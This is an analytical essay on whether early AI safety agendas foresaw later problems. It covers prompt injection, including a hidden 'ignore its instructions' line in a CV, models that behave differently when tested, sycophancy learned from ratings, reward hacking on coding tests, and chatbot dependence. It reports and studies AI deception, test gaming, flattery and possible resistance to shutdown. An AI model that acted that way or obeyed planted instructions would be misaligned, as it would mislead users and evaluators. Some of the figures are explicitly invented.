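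Etzioni later proposed warning signs that would show when to start worrying about AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, lists several of them, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered standard collections of these sentences, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Etzioni should therefore be more worried now than he was in 2016. The post also points out that putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into practical use requires solving limited versions of AI safety, so these signs are also somewhat reassuring.

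### Right about one thing and wrong about the next

With his Mars comparison, Ng forecast that dangerous AI was centuries away and advised against working on it yet. He was still repeating the comparison in March 2017 (Stanford GSB, 2017), after *Concrete Problems* had shown that the advice was wrong. The forecast could still come true.

Ng was also better at seeing where progress would come from than at judging what it would mean. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains*, he wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from labelled examples, which were in limited supply. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, but said no one could predict when a breakthrough would come. Pretraining on text later removed much of the dependence on labelled examples. In the same answer, he said he saw no "realistic path" from AI to a threat to humanity. A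 reader might have concluded that this reassurance would hold only until unsupervised learning worked.

On jobs, Ng erred in the other direction. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng expected a painful period of retraining and suggested a basic income, or perhaps paying people to study. Some people surely lost work to software by 2018, but American unemployment fell over those two years, so anyone who had planned around his date would have prepared for a crisis that didn't come. The economic effects of AI were still worth studying, and *Research Priorities* already included them.

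Hanson's case is harder to judge because his good and bad forecasts share a premise. He argued that ability depends on thousands of modules, and that better learning means getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, so progress should be slow and no single project should be able to take over. Progress has since been fast, partly because training one large network on a great deal of text improved many abilities together, and this weakens the premise. Several companies still compete near the frontier, as Hanson expected, but he may have been right about that for reasons that have little to do with modules.

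A researcher who believed all of Hanson's post in 2014 would have expected many competing projects, but also centuries to prepare for them. To get something useful from the post, the researcher had to accept the forecast about competition and reject the one about timing. Hanson based both on the same experience and the same picture of intelligence, and nothing public in 2014 showed which forecast would hold up.

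Lawrence's review has a similar problem. He was right that Bostrom had neglected data, but he was thinking largely of personal data. Later language models learned mostly from writing posted online or published in books. Better rules on personal data would have been valuable for other reasons but would have done little to prepare anyone for those models.

### How much should a warning change a researcher's mind?

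Suppose a well-read person in 2016 could have listed 70 possible concerns about AI, and ten of them had come to matter by 2026. Suppose also that critics had raised eight of those ten, along with 24 of the 60 that did not matter. These numbers are all invented.

| | Later mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics raised it | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Nobody raised it | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 70 |

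A researcher in 2016 would have had 32 warnings and no way to know how each would turn out. There were warnings about eight of the ten concerns that mattered, so a historian who starts with those ten may conclude that critics foresaw nearly everything.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a warning should have moved her. It is the share of important concerns that critics raised, divided by the share of unimportant ones that they raised:

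0.8 / 0.4 = 2

Before hearing any warning, she should put the odds that a given concern will matter at 10 to 60, or 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. A warning doubles the odds to 2 to 6, a probability of 25%. Counting gives the same answer, since 8 of the 32 concerns that critics raised mattered. If nobody raised a concern, its chance of mattering falls to 2 in 38, or about 5%.

A specific warning with a sound reason deserves more weight. Suppose five of the eight warnings about important concerns named a mechanism and gave reasons that an expert could have checked in 2016 and found convincing, but only three of the 24 warnings about unimportant concerns did. The likelihood ratio for such a warning is (5/10) / (3/60) = 10, and the chance that the concern matters rises to 5 in 8, or about 63%. Of the 24 warnings that lacked a mechanism or convincing reasons, only three, or 12.5%, were about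 concerns that mattered, which is slightly worse than picking at random from the list of 70.

This works only if the researcher can tell sound reasons from merely convincing ones. If she also finds nine of the unsound warnings convincing, 17 warnings will seem excellent to her, and five of those (29%) matter. That is barely better than treating all 32 warnings alike. The researchers who wrote the agendas had this problem with Hanson, who knew both economics and AI and argued carefully.

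Any estimate of the critics' reliability is also provisional, because many of their forecasts are still open. If four of the 24 apparent false alarms come to matter after 2026, critics will have been right about 12 of the 32 concerns they raised, or 37.5%.

### When is a 25% chance enough?

A defender of the critics could reply that nobody needs to be sure before taking a cheap precaution. Russell and colleagues had already compared safety research to home insurance. This is a good reply, and a small extension of Judge Hand's formula for negligence shows how far it goes. A precaution is worth taking if

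B < p × r × L

where B is its cost, p is the chance that the concern matters, L is the loss if it does, and r is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a precaution would prevent half of a 100-unit loss. Without a warning, the chance of the loss is 14%, so the precaution is worth about 7 units. With a warning, the chance is 25% and the precaution is worth up to 12.5 units. The warning therefore changes the decision only if the precaution costs between 7 and 12.5 units, since anything less expensive was already worth taking and anything more expensive still isn't. With a specific and well-argued warning, the chance is 63%, which would justify spending up to about 31 units.

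The reply also assumes that people know roughly what to do. "AI may disrupt society" could be true and still leave r close to zero. If researchers could act just as effectively once clearer signs appeared, they would do better to wait and avoid responding to false alarms. Waiting was reasonable for some chatbot failures, because a company can switch a chatbot off, but it was a poor approach to a system that might resist being switched off.

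Precautions can also divert resources from other uses, and that loss can be hard to see. Ng complained that fear of killer AI was already causing policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He gave no figures, and developers evidently no longer think the danger is a phantom. OpenAI recorded a 77% increase in the working weeks its staff devoted to safety and alignment between January and September 2026. That increase doesn't show whether money was well spent on the problem in 2015, but Ng was right that the money had other uses. Dafoe and Russell were right that studying a danger doesn't mean rejecting the technology, since nuclear engineers can analyse meltdowns without forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity.

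The main difficulty for a research agenda is that the time needed for precautions adds up. If each precaution in the invented example took a tenth of a research group's time, any one of them might be worthwhile, but responding to all 32 warnings would take more than three times the time the group had. The group would have to choose, and the critics' warnings wouldn't be much help with that unless some were specific and well argued. Mentioning a concern and saying who might work on it takes far less effort, perhaps an hour and two sentences, so a 25% chance easily justifies that. *Concrete Problems* did this for privacy, fairness and four other subjects, and could have done it for competition between developers.

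## Which later problems did nobody warn of at the time?

Anyone who starts with a critic from 2014–2016 and asks whether the agendas missed that critic's concern will always find a warning, because the warning was the starting point. This method therefore can't separate foreseeable problems from unforeseeable ones. Medical laboratories address the same difficulty by running a test on a negative control, a sample known to be free of the disease, because a positive result there means something is wrong with the test.

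A similar check for the agendas is to pick problems because they were prominent in 2025 and 2026, and only then look for earlier warnings. Four suitable problems are assistants that obey instructions hidden in the text they read, models that behave differently when they detect a test, flattery that models learn from human ratings, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Instructions hidden in a document

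Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody plants instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, and the assistant carries them out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview.

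*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attacks worked, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. Later models resist better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

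The closest old description comes from computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers. They used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file for its debugging notes. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it wrote its notes over the bills.

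Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed replacing broad permissions with "capabilities", each of which identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file then couldn't get the compiler to write to it.

An assistant that handles somebody's email is in a similar position, because it has its owner's permission to send and delete messages and also reads text from strangers. David C recommends a rule that two software developers worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This rule is close to Hardy's remedy, so a useful safeguard against prompt injection was available long before the agendas.

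A language model can treat text in a stranger's document as an order from its owner, whereas the compiler in Hardy's case never treated a file name as an order from the company. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the owner's instructions from the stranger's document. This weakness comes with training on text, a route to capable AI that Christiano's essay on prosaic alignment did not describe.

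Voice assistants were a closer match. In March 2016, NPR's *Listen Up* (2016) reported that a radio story about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had accidentally set off listeners' own devices, one of which reset a thermostat. In August, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) did something similar on purpose in *Hidden Voice Commands*, playing distorted spoken commands to two smartphones from about three metres away. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 95% of trials, but only 22% of human listeners could make it out. The method was less successful with "call 911", which the phones recognised 40% of the time and people 94%.

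The researchers noted that an attacker could embed such commands in a popular YouTube video, and in their slides they gave "pay John $100" as a possible future command. They also tested defences, including notifying the user whenever the device accepts a command, requiring the user to answer a spoken challenge, and using a program that detected the attacks with 99.8% accuracy. It is still sensible for AI agents to ask their owners before doing anything important.

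Carlini and colleagues presented their paper two weeks after MIRI announced the last of the four agendas, so none of the agendas could have drawn on it. The radio incident happened early enough to inform the two agendas of 2016, but a reset thermostat was weak grounds for a research topic. Russell and colleagues' heading on manipulation by outsiders is broad enough to cover prompt injection, but they describe nothing like it there. Amodei and colleagues open their discussion of reward hacking with a buffer overflow, a bug that can make a computer run data as instructions. But the agent in their example exploits the bug to raise its own reward, whereas prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the agent.

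### The same problem at three levels of detail

Whether anybody foresaw prompt injection depends on how one describes it.

| Description | Did anyone describe it before 2017? | Safeguard it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A computer treats data as instructions | yes, by the 1990s | keep data and instructions apart |
| A program uses its own authority to do what a stranger wants | yes, in 1988 | limit the program to what the stranger may do |
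| A language model approves a job applicant because of hidden text in a CV | very unlikely, since no such recruiting tools existed | test the model on CVs with hidden text |

Prompt injection looks thoroughly foreseen if it is described broadly enough to include SQL injection, which security researchers described in the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box on a web page. Programmers can prevent it by sending the commands and the visitor's text to the database separately. But the broad description is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection. David C warns that developers who expect an equally complete fix will be disappointed, because a language model has no separate place for data.

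Hardy's description is more useful. For the recruiter, it suggests letting the model comment on a CV but not approve anyone, which limits what a cheating candidate can gain. The most detailed description would have been the most useful, but nobody could have written it in 2016 without guessing how a whole product would work.

Whether a problem counts as having been warned of can depend heavily on how much detail the historian requires. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 people wrote about the risks of AI in 2015, a later problem has five distinguishing features, and each writer had an independent 30% chance of describing any one of them. The chance that at least one writer described a particular feature is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. The chance that at least one writer described all three features in a particular set is 1 − (1 − 0.3³)²⁰, or about 42%. For all five features, it is about 5%.

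The same passage can count as a correct or a failed prediction, depending on how literally it is read. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and therefore rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours the bleach down the drain. This has not come true of office cleaning, but it is also an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and it fits the programs that cheat on coding tests in 2026 very well.

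A warning should therefore have been specific enough to suggest an experiment or safeguard that researchers were not already planning, rather than just a subject to work on. Hardy's article passes this test, but "hackers will attack AI" does not. Hindsight can still affect the judgment, because someone who knows the outcome can think of the right experiment from even a vague hint. To limit this, the warning should either propose the experiment or safeguard itself or lead to it in a single obvious step.

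### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test results are misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

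The sentence in *Concrete Problems* about agents that see through a trip wire describes this quite well. Taylor and colleagues explain why an agent might hide its faults in this way. Programmers who find a mistake in a system's objective will want to correct it. A system that knows this has an incentive to hide the mistake, because it is unlikely to achieve its current objective once the programmers give it a new one. Taylor and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writing by Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

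Their most useful remark on the subject is that any safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. A system could discover that a conversation is a test, so a researcher who took this remark seriously would have asked of every planned test whether its result would still mean anything if the system knew about it.

Researchers in this period also suggested ideas for experiments. In 2015, Goertzel proposed studying the treacherous turn in weak AI systems. Amodei and colleagues suggested defending against reward hacking with "adversarial blinding", which would train an agent so that it could not understand some part of its environment, such as how it earns its reward. The idea could easily have been extended to blind an agent to signs that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language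 Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues with a similar aim. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

The warnings therefore satisfy the rule, but they led readers to expect models to behave better than usual when they notice a test. In December 2026 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reported the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the underlying study, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

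The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, but they did not always identify the test's purpose. When they identified it correctly, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought it was a test of resisting prompt injection, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a planted trick. Neither the trip-wire sentence nor the argument about concealed mistakes covers a model that fails a safety test by misreading it. A tester who expects models to behave better when they know they are being tested will adjust the scores in the wrong direction.

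Nobody yet knows which effect is more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how much or in which direction this changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

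### Flattery learned from ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief they have expressed. Much of it seems to come from how developers train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed such comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

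A slight preference can turn into a strong habit, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically. In the usual version of the method, if people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one with probability P, the learned scores of the two answers differ by

r(flattering) − r(frank) = ln(P/(1 − P))

Training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two answers' scores and β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behaviour. Suppose the chatbot originally gives each answer half the time and people choose flattery 55% of the time, so the scores differ by 0.2. With β = 0.1, training raises the odds of flattery from 1 to about 7.4, and the chatbot now flatters 88% of the time.

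The 2016 agendas describe most of this problem. Amodei and colleagues would ideally reward their cleaning robot for how happy the user would be after examining the office in detail for a few hours. That would take too much time, so the designer uses a signal that is easier to obtain, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" A robot trained on that signal might sweep the mess under a rug. Taylor and colleagues discuss training a system to take actions that people rate highly, and cite a 2009 method in which a program pursues short-term human approval. They also imagine a system that is supposed to provide lunch but produces something that only looks like a sandwich to the camera and the person in the room. Christiano made the same point in 2015 with the example of a party planner that learns to produce plans that look good.

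As a safeguard, Amodei and colleagues proposed combining the easily collected signal with occasional careful judgments, so that the system could learn when the signal is reliable. A chatbot developer who followed this advice would have checked whether the answers people liked at first glance were still the ones they preferred after careful study. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a sharply critical opinion post, blames the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o model on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-up is roughly the chatbot equivalent of a user seeming happy on seeing the office. The flattery became so bad that OpenAI had to withdraw an update.

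Safety researchers anticipated this problem best of the four, but their examples don't include a person who enjoys the deception. The robot's owner would be annoyed to find the mess under the rug, but someone who is told that his business plan is brilliant can read the whole answer and still prefer it to the truth. Closer inspection is therefore a weaker remedy for this kind of deception.

### People who told a chatbot they loved it

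Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on it for comfort or company to an extent that harms the user. The same opinion post says that GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of suicides that chatbots encouraged and of "LLM psychosis", in which users develop delusions during long conversations with a language model. The post makes this accusation without measuring the harms, which only partly overlap with emotional dependence.

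In 2015, the New York Times reported facts that might have prompted a warning. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*, an article published the week after Tay failed, quotes its report on XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese predecessor. Millions of young people exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. They often turned to it when they had lost a job or had a broken heart, and often told it "I love you". Some used it to convince their parents that they were in a relationship.

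None of this came with a warning. The quoted report praises XiaoIce's sense of humour and listening skills, and Microsoft regarded the chatbot as a success. Despite the passage about love, the Santa Clara article raises a different concern, that a robotic voice might seem less jarring to people who already had to censor their own conversations. The report about XiaoIce fails the rule because a researcher who believed every word of it would not have known whether to study loneliness, limit how long people could chat, or do nothing. There was also a decent reason to do nothing, since someone who talks to a chatbot after a breakup may simply feel better.

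A much older warning, from Joseph Weizenbaum, comes closer. He wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and argued in a 1976 book that computers should not take over work such as psychotherapy. This specific safeguard would have ruled out some of the uses that later caused concern. But his main reason was that such work requires human understanding and respect, not that users would come to depend on the machine. None of the four agendas lists people's attachment to machines among its topics.

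Even among problems chosen for their later prominence, the check found none that clearly lacked a precursor. The existence of a precursor is therefore poor evidence that a gap in the agendas was foreseeable, and the judgment has to depend mostly on what the precursor would have led a researcher to do. Precursors are missing only for details, such as the model that misreads a safety test, and their absence is weak evidence that nobody had the idea. The name "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, so an earlier writer would have used other words for it, and anyone who worried about XiaoIce's users in 2015 may well have done so in Chinese.
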